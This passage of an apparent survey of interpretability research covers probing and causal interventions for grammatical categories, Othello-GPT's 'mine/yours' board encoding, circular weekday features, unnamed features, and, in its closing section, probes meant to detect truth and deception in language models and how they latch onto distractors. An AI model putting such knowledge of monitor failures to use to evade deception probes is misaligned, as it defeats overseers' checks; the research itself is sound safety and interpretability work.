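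Elazar and colleagues recognise this problem and say they remove only an approximation of the property. As a check, they added the correct label to each changed vector as extra numbers and retrained the prediction layer. Restoring the coarse part-of-speech tags raised accuracy on hidden words to 66%, above the original 57%. They take such recoveries as evidence that the removal was selective. But the correct tag is a strong hint about a hidden word, so it could also have made up for the loss of other information.

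Later methods do less damage. *LEACE* (2023) notes that the original procedure often needs dozens of rounds, and repeats the part-of-speech experiment with an erasure method that needs far fewer. It finds that part of speech has its effect mainly in layer 11, although probes recover the tags best from earlier layers. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect for visible words in layer 11, a loss of 41 points. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that LEACE and mean projection (the method in the example above) passed control tests in two settings where the original procedure failed.

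Even a perfect erasure of this type also changes features correlated with the label. To hide the label from every linear probe, it has to give the labelled groups the same average vector, so it has to change every feature on which those averages differ.

Meaning is a likely example of such a feature. A probe for dependency trees might link *dog* to *barked* partly because dogs bark. To test for this, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, replaced many of the content words in sentences with UD trees with nonsense words that had matching grammatical endings, so each sentence kept its tree. They trained two probes on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 representations of normal sentences, and tested them on the nonsense versions.

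The share of correct links that one probe found fell by 15.4 percentage points on average, although with BERT it still beat a baseline of context-free word vectors by 20.4 points. The other probe, Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, was scored by how well its predicted distances correlated with the real ones. On this measure, BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and GPT-2 did slightly worse than a baseline that links neighbouring words.

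Some of the probes' success on ordinary text therefore probably came from meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell rightly draw no conclusion about BERT itself, because the probes were not trained on nonsense words and might have done better if they had been. But the result makes interventions on trees harder to interpret. If a syntax probe also relies on meaning, erasing the information it uses may remove meaning too, and worse predictions would not show that the model depended on the tree.

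### Probe scores and grammatical choices

If models rely on the trees that probes recover, one might expect the models with the most recoverable trees to make the fewest grammatical mistakes. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this with 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three probes on UD trees: the structural probe, a variant that can only rotate and stretch the vectors, and a probe that picks each word's head. They applied the probes to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP, and measured how often each model gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. They then fitted a line across the models,

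BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · (probe score) + error

| Probe | β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural probe | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotate-and-stretch variant | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-picking probe | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

With a slope of 0.133, a model whose probe score is 10 points higher would be expected to score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. This weak relationship could be due to chance, and it accounts for only about 5% of the variation between models.

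Agarwal and colleagues then examined BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena separately. Results were significant only for anaphor agreement, as in "Many girls insulted themselves", and only with two of the three probes. They distrust even these results, because a control probe trained on similarities between context-free word vectors also predicted accuracy on one phenomenon, irregular forms. For subject–verb agreement, where one would expect syntax to matter most, all three slopes were slightly negative and far from significant.

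The results were similar for individual sentences. For four difficult sets of sentence pairs, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe had found the link that should decide the answer, such as the link from subject to verb. In three of the sets, for most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong only 40–60% of the time. Unrelated outcomes would agree about as often. For example, if the probe and the model were each independently right on 60% of sentences, they would agree on 52%.

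As its authors acknowledge, the study did not intervene on the models, so its results can't show that models ignore syntactic trees. A model might rely on a tree that these probes recover poorly, and 32 models may be too few to detect a modest relationship. The probes' targets all came from UD, and another scheme might have predicted the models' choices better. But the study is good evidence against using a probe's score to judge how well a model handles grammar.

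### A direction for singular and plural

The evidence that models use a human category is much stronger for grammatical number. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, studied how Google's left-to-right model Gemma 2B predicts a singular or plural verb form, such as *has* or *have*. They used pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, as in "The executive that embarrassed…" and "The executives that embarrassed…".

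They mainly used activation patching. They ran the model on both sentences, copied the output of one component from one run into the other, and measured how far this moved the model's preference towards the other verb form. Among the attention heads, which move information between words, one head in layer 13 had the largest effect. Its outputs for singular and plural subjects separated clearly along one direction. A neuron in the same layer responded to this direction, promoting *are* and *were* when its value was positive and *is*, *has* and *was* when it was negative.

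They then took the direction v from the English sentences and added or subtracted it while the model processed Spanish ones:

new output of the head = old output ± α · v

where α sets the strength. Adding v to sentences with singular subjects made the model prefer plural verbs, and subtracting it from sentences with plural subjects did the reverse. The other words near the top of the model's predictions mostly stayed the same. This comes close to meeting Harding's criterion.

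Ferrando and Costa-jussà found v with principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation without using labels. But they had built the sentences to vary in number, so this doesn't show that number is salient in ordinary text. The match with "singular" and "plural" isn't exact, because the neuron's negative values also promoted some rarer plural verbs in other languages, such as the Spanish *continúan* ("they continue"). Ferrando and Costa-jussà found similar heads in two other Gemma models, although in Gemma 2 2B the English direction fully reversed the Spanish predictions only for plural subjects. They warn that the results may not apply to other model families or more distant languages.

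*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) covered more languages and features. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which describe a vector as a sum of a few units, on the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They also trained probes on UD's labels for number, gender, tense and similar features in 23 languages, and picked the 32 units that most influenced each probe. Up to half of these units were the same across languages. One was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

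Erasing every unit shared by at least two languages reduced the average accuracy of Llama's probes to 61%. Erasing only the most widely shared quarter of those units reduced it nearly as much, to 64%. The probes therefore depended on shared units, but they are not part of the model, so this doesn't show that Llama itself uses those units.

A translation experiment provides evidence that the model's behaviour depends on the labelled features. Brinkmann and colleagues set a single unit to an extreme value while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the number, tense or gender in the translation, and rarely changed the other features they tested. However, they chose the units by hand, often had to use values outside the naturally occurring range, and sometimes got nonsense. They also noticed that some units with a strong effect on a probe had little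 effect on the model's output.

UD may also separate these features more sharply than the model does. On average, two feature values shared 14% of their multilingual units, but "singular" and "masculine" shared 41%. Languages often express number and gender in the same word, as in the French pronoun *il*. UD records them as separate features, but an intervention on one might affect the other. Brinkmann and colleagues think language models probably use different concepts from people, and advise caution in applying human concepts to them.

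### Agreement in 29 languages

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, carried out the broadest of these patching studies, with 29 languages and five model families. They gave each model prompts of the form "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", translated into the other languages, and changed the pronoun. They then patched one attention head at a time and measured how much of the preference for the right ending it restored:

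recovery = (Δ(patched) − Δ(other pronoun)) / (Δ(right pronoun) − Δ(other pronoun))

Here Δ is the model's score for the right ending minus its score for the other. If Δ is 4 with the right pronoun, −2 with the other and −0.5 after patching, then patching the head has restored a quarter of the difference.

Doing this for every head shows which heads matter in each language. In the 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject, the important heads overlapped substantially. They overlapped less with the important heads in the four languages whose verbs stayed the same in the tested cases. English falls in between because only its third person singular has its own ending (*speaks*). It resembled the first group more when the prompt required that ending.

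This last result suggests that the shared heads help choose a visible ending. English grammar distinguishes the first person from the second, but the verb is *speak* in both, and the resemblance was weaker in cases like this. In Kulmizev and Nivre's terms, the heads may be tied more closely to a coding property than to an abstract category of person. Gidi and colleagues note that their prompts are unlike ordinary sentences, that they examined only cases where the model chose the right form, and that they did not trace how later components use the heads' output.

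Other work suggests that the mechanism for agreement is not unique and does not quite match the grammarian's category. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 small networks of connections for subject–verb agreement from five models. On average, these kept about 90% or more of the full model's accuracy. Yet even networks extracted from different samples of similar sentences often consisted of different connections, so finding one network doesn't mean that it is the only one that can handle agreement.

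*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an autoencoder unit that contributes to plural agreement on later verbs but is distinctively active on animate plural nouns. UD gives *dogs* and *tables* the same plural label. If the finding holds up, this model's agreement depends partly on a narrower class, animate plurals, that a probe for "plural" would not reveal.

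Interventions have also begun to test more than subject-verb agreement. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) includes pronoun gender and the contrast between "I know that she saw the…" and "I know what she saw", where *what* replaces the object. As a control, it uses the same sentences with arbitrary words in place of the target words. An intervention on grammar shouldn't carry over to these. If it did, it would probably be changing predictions in general.

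### Single features and whole schemes

The causal evidence is therefore strongest for grammatical number, at least for choosing verb forms. The evidence for tense and gender is more limited because it comes mainly from the translation experiment. For parts of speech, the evidence supports a division between function words and content words better than it supports any full set of tags.

Number is also one of the categories on which annotation schemes differ least. UD and the Penn Treebank record it differently, but both distinguish *key* from *keys*. Causal evidence that a model uses number therefore favours neither scheme, and it does not show whether the model treats adjectives or auxiliaries as separate classes.

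No experiment described here provides comparable support for a whole annotation scheme. The closest attempts alter the vectors so that a syntax probe would recover a different tree. Agarwal and colleagues report that Tucker, Qian and Levy did this in 2021 and changed the models' behaviour in predictable ways, but that the effects were not robust across models or probes.

Agreement depends on structure, since a verb agrees with its subject even when another noun is closer, but several trees can describe that dependence. In "The keys have been lost", *keys* determines the form of *have*. SUD links these two words directly, while UD attaches both to *lost*. If an intervention changes *keys* to singular and makes the model prefer *has*, the result fits either tree. To support one tree over the other, researchers would need an intervention for which UD and SUD lead to different predictions about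 the output, which may be hard to construct because the two schemes are nearly equivalent.

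## Could models rely on features that people have no names for?

The interventions on grammatical number worked because the researchers already had a name for what they wanted to change. A model may also use features that match no existing human concept closely. Some researchers call these features "alien", but the word blurs five cases:

- The model's category is finer or coarser than ours.
- The model's category cuts across ours, taking in part of one class and part of another.
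- The category is familiar, but it is carried by a pattern over many neurons.
- The model has a continuous or curved quantity where we expect separate classes.
- The model uses a feature that nobody can describe.

Only the last would leave us without words, and in language models it has the least evidence.

### Familiar categories that look strange

Earlier sections described finer categories, such as animate plurals and decimals in percentages, and a possible coarser one, the division between function words and content words. A few ordinary words describe each of these, so annotators could write labels for them.

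A category spread over many neurons needs no new label. In the hypothetical four-word model, the first number separated nouns from verbs. If we rotate the four points by 45 degrees, *book* moves to (0, 1.4), *books* to (1.4, 0), *sings* to (−1.4, 0) and *sing* to (0, −1.4). The distances between the words stay the same, but neither number now separates nouns from verbs. Their sum still does, because it is 1.4 for both nouns and −1.4 for both verbs. Someone inspecting one number at a time would find nothing recognisable, but a linear probe would identify the category perfectly. In a real model, Gemma 2B, the direction for singular and plural is a pattern over many numbers in an attention head's output.

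### Black and white, or mine and yours

Categories that cut across ours are harder to detect. The label-free probes in an earlier section, for example, grouped small cardinals such as *three* with ordinals such as *third*. The best-studied case comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A player captures the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line between two of the player's own, and every move must capture at least one disc.

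Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as A4, with no information about the board or the rules. The trained model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained model.

To find out whether the model tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Linear probes mislabelled at least 20.4% of squares at every layer. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would mislabel about 23.5%. The linear probes had learned very little about colour. Probes with a hidden layer mislabelled only 1.7% of squares at the best layer. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board,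 it did not do so in a simple linear form.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same model but changed the labels. It labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The error rates given here are the lowest the paper found at any layer.

| Probe | Labels | Error rate |
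|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. If colour c is 1 for black and −1 for white, then

c = m · t

A model that stores m and t separately has all the information about colour, but a linear probe can't fully recover it, just as it couldn't recover the *-s* labels in the four-word model. In the four-word model, the probe could still get three of the four groups right. It does worse here because probes are usually trained to give accurate probabilities, and when the combinations of m and t are equally common, a linear probe scores best by giving black and white equal chances.

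The rules of the game make "mine" and "yours" more natural labels for the model than "black" and "white". One rule for legal moves covers both players if it mentions only one's own discs and the opponent's, while a rule about black and white needs a separate version for each player. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that people picture the board in black and white, but the model alternates between playing the two sides. It found that a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" succeeded even on a model with a single layer.

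Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. To change a disc's owner, they added the direction p for the new label at every layer:

x′ = x + α · p

They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, against 2.72 when the vectors were not edited. Editing the vectors with a nonlinear probe for colour, as Li and colleagues had done, gave an average of 0.12.

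Both edits worked, but that isn't evidence for one set of labels over the other. On Black's turn, changing a disc from black to white is the same as changing it from "mine" to "yours", so both descriptions predict the same new set of legal moves. The better evidence for "mine" and "yours" is that a single direction works on both players' turns. Some attention heads also attend only to the current player's moves, or only to the opponent's.

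The original labels described the board accurately, and the nonlinear probe recovered them almost perfectly. But they led researchers to mistake a simple encoding of something else for a complicated encoding of colour. A researcher who had tried only nonlinear probes would have had no reason to suspect this. "Mine" is an everyday word, so the difficulty was in thinking to try it, not in lacking a name for it.

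### Days of the week on a circle

A seven-class probe for the days of the week treats them as unordered labels. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange them in order around a circle. If we number the days from 0 to 6, day a lies near

(cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7))

A linear probe can separate each point on this circle from the other six, so it could label all seven days correctly without revealing the circle.

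Engels and colleagues found the circle by grouping sparse autoencoder units with similar directions, then looking for groups whose activity did not break down into simpler features. A location, for example, can be split into latitude and longitude, which they treat as independent, and dog breeds can be split into separate features that are never active together. A circle can't be split in either way, because its two coordinates depend on each other and are usually both active.

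To test whether models use the circle, the researchers asked questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" They replaced the starting day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the vector to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 also had the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, about as many as expected from guessing.

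*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B adds two days by converting the starting day into its representation of ordinary numbers, adding in a format based on tens, and converting the sum back into a day. It uses the same neurons for months and hours. The circle carries information about the starting day, as the earlier interventions showed, but the model does the addition elsewhere, not by moving two steps around the circle.

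Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle represents time continuously. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this more thoroughly in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, and found seven separate states arranged in a circle.

When they moved a vector steadily around the circle at an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. They also measured the vectors for "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 hours filled in for the time. The hour shifted the vector by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Steering along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train,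 but steering in a direction outside it moved the prediction by one or two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also checked ordinary web text, where the weekdays again fell into seven clusters with little between them. So for weekdays, the human classes were right, and the researchers had added the smooth curve. But a list of seven labels still leaves out the days' circular order.

Engels and colleagues describe a clearer example of a continuous quantity in an artificial setting. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from a simple random process and found that it represented probabilities in a fractal pattern, as theory had predicted. None of these experiments shows a continuous or curved feature where linguists expect grammatical classes, though borderline words like *worth* would be a good place to look for one.

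### Features that nobody can describe

The strongest example of a predictive feature that people can't describe comes from image classifiers. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make a classifier label a dog as a cat. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that these changes exploit real regularities in photographs.

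They altered training images in this way and gave each one the label that the fooled classifier had chosen. To a person, most of the new labels would look wrong, such as "cat" on a photograph of a dog. They then trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It was right about 63% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing among the 10 classes. In a harder version, all the images in a class received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but accuracy was still about 44%.

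The new classifier could do this only if the invisible changes contained patterns that also occur in normal photographs of cats. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features, because a small change to the image can reverse them. We can say what they predict and measure how well, but we can't describe what they look like.

Othello-GPT may use something similar on a small scale. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model had often worked out the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that it uses a shortcut for crowded boards, perhaps based on whether an empty square is surrounded by the player's discs, but they did not identify it. The model still uses its representation of the board late in the game, since editing that representation continued to change the predictions correctly. More research may be all that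 is needed to describe such a shortcut.

Work on game-playing systems also shows that people can learn concepts they previously lacked. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes a 2023 study in which Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, all world champions in some form of the game. The grandmasters were able to learn the concepts, which were new to them. However, AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so it had more opportunity to depart from human ideas than a model trained on human writing.

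No experiment described here has shown that a language model has a comparable feature, one that affects its output and that people have tried and failed to describe. The uninterpretable clusters in BERT are candidates, but nobody has shown that BERT uses them.

### A proposal for new words

Hewitt and colleagues argue that we should expect such mismatches and invent words for them. They assume that people and machines divide the world differently, even where their concepts seem to coincide. For example, OpenAI researchers found a neuron in 2017 that tracked the sentiment of reviews reasonably well, and people called it the "sentiment neuron". Because of the name, we may assume that the neuron matches the human concept of sentiment in cases nobody has checked. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new label, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder to look for differences.

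They also think that using words keeps explanations at a useful level of detail. A complete account of a network's arithmetic is too specific to apply to another case, and a statement such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is too vague to predict much. People keep using a word like *doomscroll* when it is general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a longer description in existing words may always be possible, but they compare relying on one to talking about houses without the word *house*. Every mention would be lengthy, and we couldn't form *houseboat* or *courthouse*. This is a good argument that new words would be convenient. It doesn't support the title's claim that existing vocabulary is insufficient, because a long description in existing words would still describe the feature.

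The argument also assumes that human and machine concepts differ, when this should be measured. In Othello-GPT, an existing word fit very well. A new label would have discouraged researchers from reading too much into "black" and "white", but they would still have had to discover what the label meant.

In their first experiments, Hewitt and colleagues taught a model new words by adding a vector for each word to its vocabulary and training only those vectors, using examples of preferred and rejected answers. Two of the words stood for human ideas, the length of a response and the diversity of several responses, and using them in a prompt produced the intended behaviour. A third stood for the model's own notion of a good response. It was the only one meant to convey a concept from the model to people, and the researchers used it to study what the model rated highly.

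A follow-up by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught models new words for properties such as flattery and incorrect answers, then asked the models what the words meant. To check an answer, the researchers replaced the new word in a prompt with the model's description and measured whether the description had the same effect. Some descriptions contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, words that seem unrelated to a human reader but cause similar behaviour in the model. This is some evidence that models make associations that people don't share. But the researchers chose the properties themselves, so the method wasn't searching for categories that people lack.

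### What a model can put into words

A different way to look for unnamed features is to ask how much of a model's representation corresponds to words at all. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this in several of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how a small change to a vector h at layer ℓ affects the final-layer vectors at the same and later positions, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

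J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

Multiplying a vector by this matrix, then applying the model's step for choosing words, gives a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model output, immediately or later in the text. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at intermediate layers included *spider*, which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for *spider* with the one for *ant*, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

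They found that this verbalizable part accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the vectors but has a large influence on some tasks. After the model had read a Spanish passage, they swapped *Spanish* for *French* in this part of its vectors. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

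Grammar mostly behaved like the Spanish continuation. In one test, the next word of a passage had to be an adjective. When asked only to predict the word, the model chose *unacceptable*, and *adjective* was not among the top words on the list. When asked what part of speech would come next, *adjective* appeared at three positions in the same passage. Removing the strongest verbalizable directions hardly affected the model's judgments of whether sentences were acceptable, but it reduced accuracy on questions like the one about the spider almost to zero.

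The model can therefore choose an adjective without preparing to output the word "adjective". Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that the model represents and uses the property in both cases. The model clearly uses something that leads to an adjective, but what it uses might be a narrower class, such as words that can complete this phrase. The test compares answers and word lists, so it can't show whether the class has the same boundaries as the linguist's category.

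The remaining 90% or more of the variation includes features that people have names for, so its size doesn't show how much is alien. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares it to the brain activity that controls posture and breathing, which we don't consciously follow but which physiologists can describe. Gurnee and colleagues report that the autoencoder features outside the verbalizable part are mostly low-level syntactic and bookkeeping features. One example is the length of a line of text, which the model used to decide where to break lines, although neither *forty* nor any other number appeared on the list.

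The method also can't find a concept without a name, because each entry on the list is a single item from the model's vocabulary. Even "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't make sense of some lists, and say they don't know whether these reflect noise, concepts without one-word names, or content they failed to recognise.

### The argument from convergence

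Language models are likely to share many of our categories because they learn from human writing, and a distinction that affects what people write next is useful for predicting it. For example, English writers choose between *is* and *are* according to the subject's number, so a model that tracks number will predict the verb better.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed more broadly that as models become larger and learn more tasks, fewer representations will serve all of those tasks, and separately trained models will converge on a shared description of the world. They tested this by giving images to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each image and its caption, they measured what share of the nearest neighbours in one model were also nearest neighbours in the other. Better language models matched the vision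 models more closely, but the score reached only about 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether this indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

In a later test, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that common measures of similarity tend to be higher for larger models, even when their representations are no more alike. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but models still agreed on which items were close neighbours. If that holds up, different models may agree on which things are alike without dividing them into the same classes.

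Models can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. Ilyas and colleagues argued that an altered image often fools several classifiers because they have learned the same non-robust features, which people don't see. Shared features can come from patterns in the training text. Gupta and colleagues cite work suggesting that statistical regularities in text can produce circular arrangements, which might explain why GPT-2 arranges the weekdays in a circle but can't calculate with them.

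Hewitt and colleagues reject the idea that larger models will come to share all our concepts. They expect the gap between our concepts and those of machines to widen as machines surpass people, because by definition we don't yet know how to do what such machines can do. This prediction is plausible for abilities like AlphaZero's chess, but it has little bearing on ordinary grammar. Tracking grammatical number helps a model predict human text much more than separating auxiliaries from main verbs exactly where UD does.

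### Why unnamed features are easy to miss

Researchers have found few features in language models that people can't describe, but this is limited evidence that such features are rare, because the methods used tend to filter them out. A probe needs labels, so it can't be trained on a category nobody has thought of. Methods that don't need labels can find such a category, but researchers usually publish the groups they can explain. Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of autoencoder units by how well they fitted the definition of a feature that can't be split. The group for weekdays ranked ninth, the one for years 15th and the one for months 28th. The researchers say they are unsure whether they failed to interpret some of the other high-scoring groups or whether there are few such features to find.

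Automatic descriptions add to the problem, since a vague phrase such as "words in formal contexts" can make an unfamiliar feature look familiar.

Not every uninterpretable result is a sign of a concept that people lack. Some clusters are by-products of the clustering algorithm, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the autoencoder features that changed from run to run mattered little individually. A feature nobody can name should meet the same standard as one with a name. It should reappear when researchers repeat the analysis, and altering it should change the model's output consistently on new text.

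Ilyas and colleagues' experiment shows that researchers can confirm a feature is real before they can describe it. They tested whether a classifier that had learned from the invisible patterns could recognise ordinary photographs, and they didn't need to know what the patterns were to do so. Researchers could test an unnamed group of units in a language model similarly, by switching it off, recording which predictions change, and checking whether the same kinds change in other texts.

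## Do probes for truth, deception and harm make the same assumption?

Researchers also train probes to detect truth, deception and harm, usually because they want to catch a model misbehaving. As with probes for grammar, they pick a concept, collect or write labelled examples, and fit a probe, often a single direction, to the model's representations of those examples.

### Statements labelled true or false

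Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, re-examined truth probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on 6,084 short statements about animals, cities, companies and similar subjects. For example, "Tripoli is a city in Libya" is labelled "true" and "Rome is the name of a country" is labelled "false". The probe's input is the model's vector at the end of a statement. To check that a probe had not just learned facts about one subject, Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth.

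Researchers bring in the human category through the labels, as they do when they pick a treebank, and also through their choice of sentences. Treebank annotators have to tag every word in a text, including awkward ones like *worth*, so their disagreements end up in the data, but people who build a truth dataset can leave awkward cases out. Levinstein and Herrmann give "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices" as sentences that nobody could label with confidence. A probe's accuracy on a dataset without such sentences doesn't measure how it treats them. Some doubtful cases get in anyway, such as the claim that humans have five senses.

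Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for Meta's LLaMA 30b and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". With vectors from the last layer, the probes were 82.6% accurate on scientific facts but 40.8% accurate on their negations, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negations only to 52.6%.

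They concluded that the probes had probably learned something that coincides with truth in the training data. Their candidates include "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". Likewise, with only *book* and *sing* from the earlier four-word model, we couldn't tell whether a probe tracked part of speech or number.

### Truth without labels

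In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find truth with a probe trained without labels for which statements were true. They wanted a method that would still work when people can't judge the answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

It starts with a yes-or-no question and makes a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The most obvious difference between the two vectors is that one text ends in *Yes* and the other in *No*. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" vector from all the "Yes" vectors, and likewise for "No". A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no), and training minimises the sum of two terms:

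consistency loss = (p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))²

confidence loss = min(p(yes), p(no))²

If p(yes) is 0.9 and p(no) is 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04. Neither loss depends on which answer is correct. Without the confidence term, the probe could reduce its loss to zero by always assigning 0.5 to both answers.

Averaged over five models and 10 datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions in front of the real one, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used the labels to score each probe both ways round and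 kept the better result.

CCS resembles the label-free methods for grammar and has the same weakness. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, and set p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so both terms of the loss are 0.

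The proof shows only that such probes are possible. Whether training finds them depends on what is prominent in the vectors, so Farquhar and colleagues added a distraction. They paired prompts that called the same film review "positive" and "negative", and added the word *Banana* to the prompts for half of the reviews and *Shed* to the rest. Without the extra words, label-free methods recovered the reviews' sentiment well from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Adding the words reduced accuracy on sentiment to chance (50%). Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead separated *Banana* from *Shed* perfectly.

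*Banana* appears in both texts of a pair, so a probe that detected only that word would give both texts the same score and fail the consistency test. To achieve a low loss, the probe has to score "positive" higher with one word and "negative" higher with the other. A linear probe could not detect this kind of combination in the four-word model. Chinchilla's vectors must therefore represent the combination as a separate direction, even though it doesn't help judge the review.

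In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, who "thinks it is positive" or "thinks it is negative". The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Ordinary text is full of other people's opinions, so the same error could occur when these methods are used to find what a model represents as true.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the failure in terms of salience. Subtracting the averages removes the most salient difference within the pairs, and CCS then assumes that the next most salient one is knowledge. Burns and colleagues had reported that truth was often salient, which may be right on their prompts, but we can't use CCS to determine when it is.

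Levinstein and Herrmann also tried CCS on plain statements and their negations, and got between 50% and 57% accuracy. In two of the three layers they reported, the probe had learned which sentences contained a negation, even though subtracting the averages was supposed to hide that. They argue that no test of logical coherence can isolate truth, because "true and commonly believed" obeys the laws of probability too. Their argument doesn't quite fit CCS, because when a truth is not commonly believed, neither it nor its negation is both true and commonly believed. The probe would give both a 0, and the consistency loss would be 1. But their other example, "believed by most people", passes the consistency test wherever most people have an opinion, and Farquhar and colleagues' proof covers the general case.

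### Which kinds of truth go together?

Later work has reported better results for truth probes trained with labels, as long as the training examples are varied. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4, but up to layer 10 they got the negated versions almost exactly backwards. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both. The failure in early layers can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, since they used layers near the end of the model.

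The wording of the sentences doesn't seem to reveal their labels either. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tried to predict the labels of several truth datasets from the text alone, and did little better than chance on most of them.

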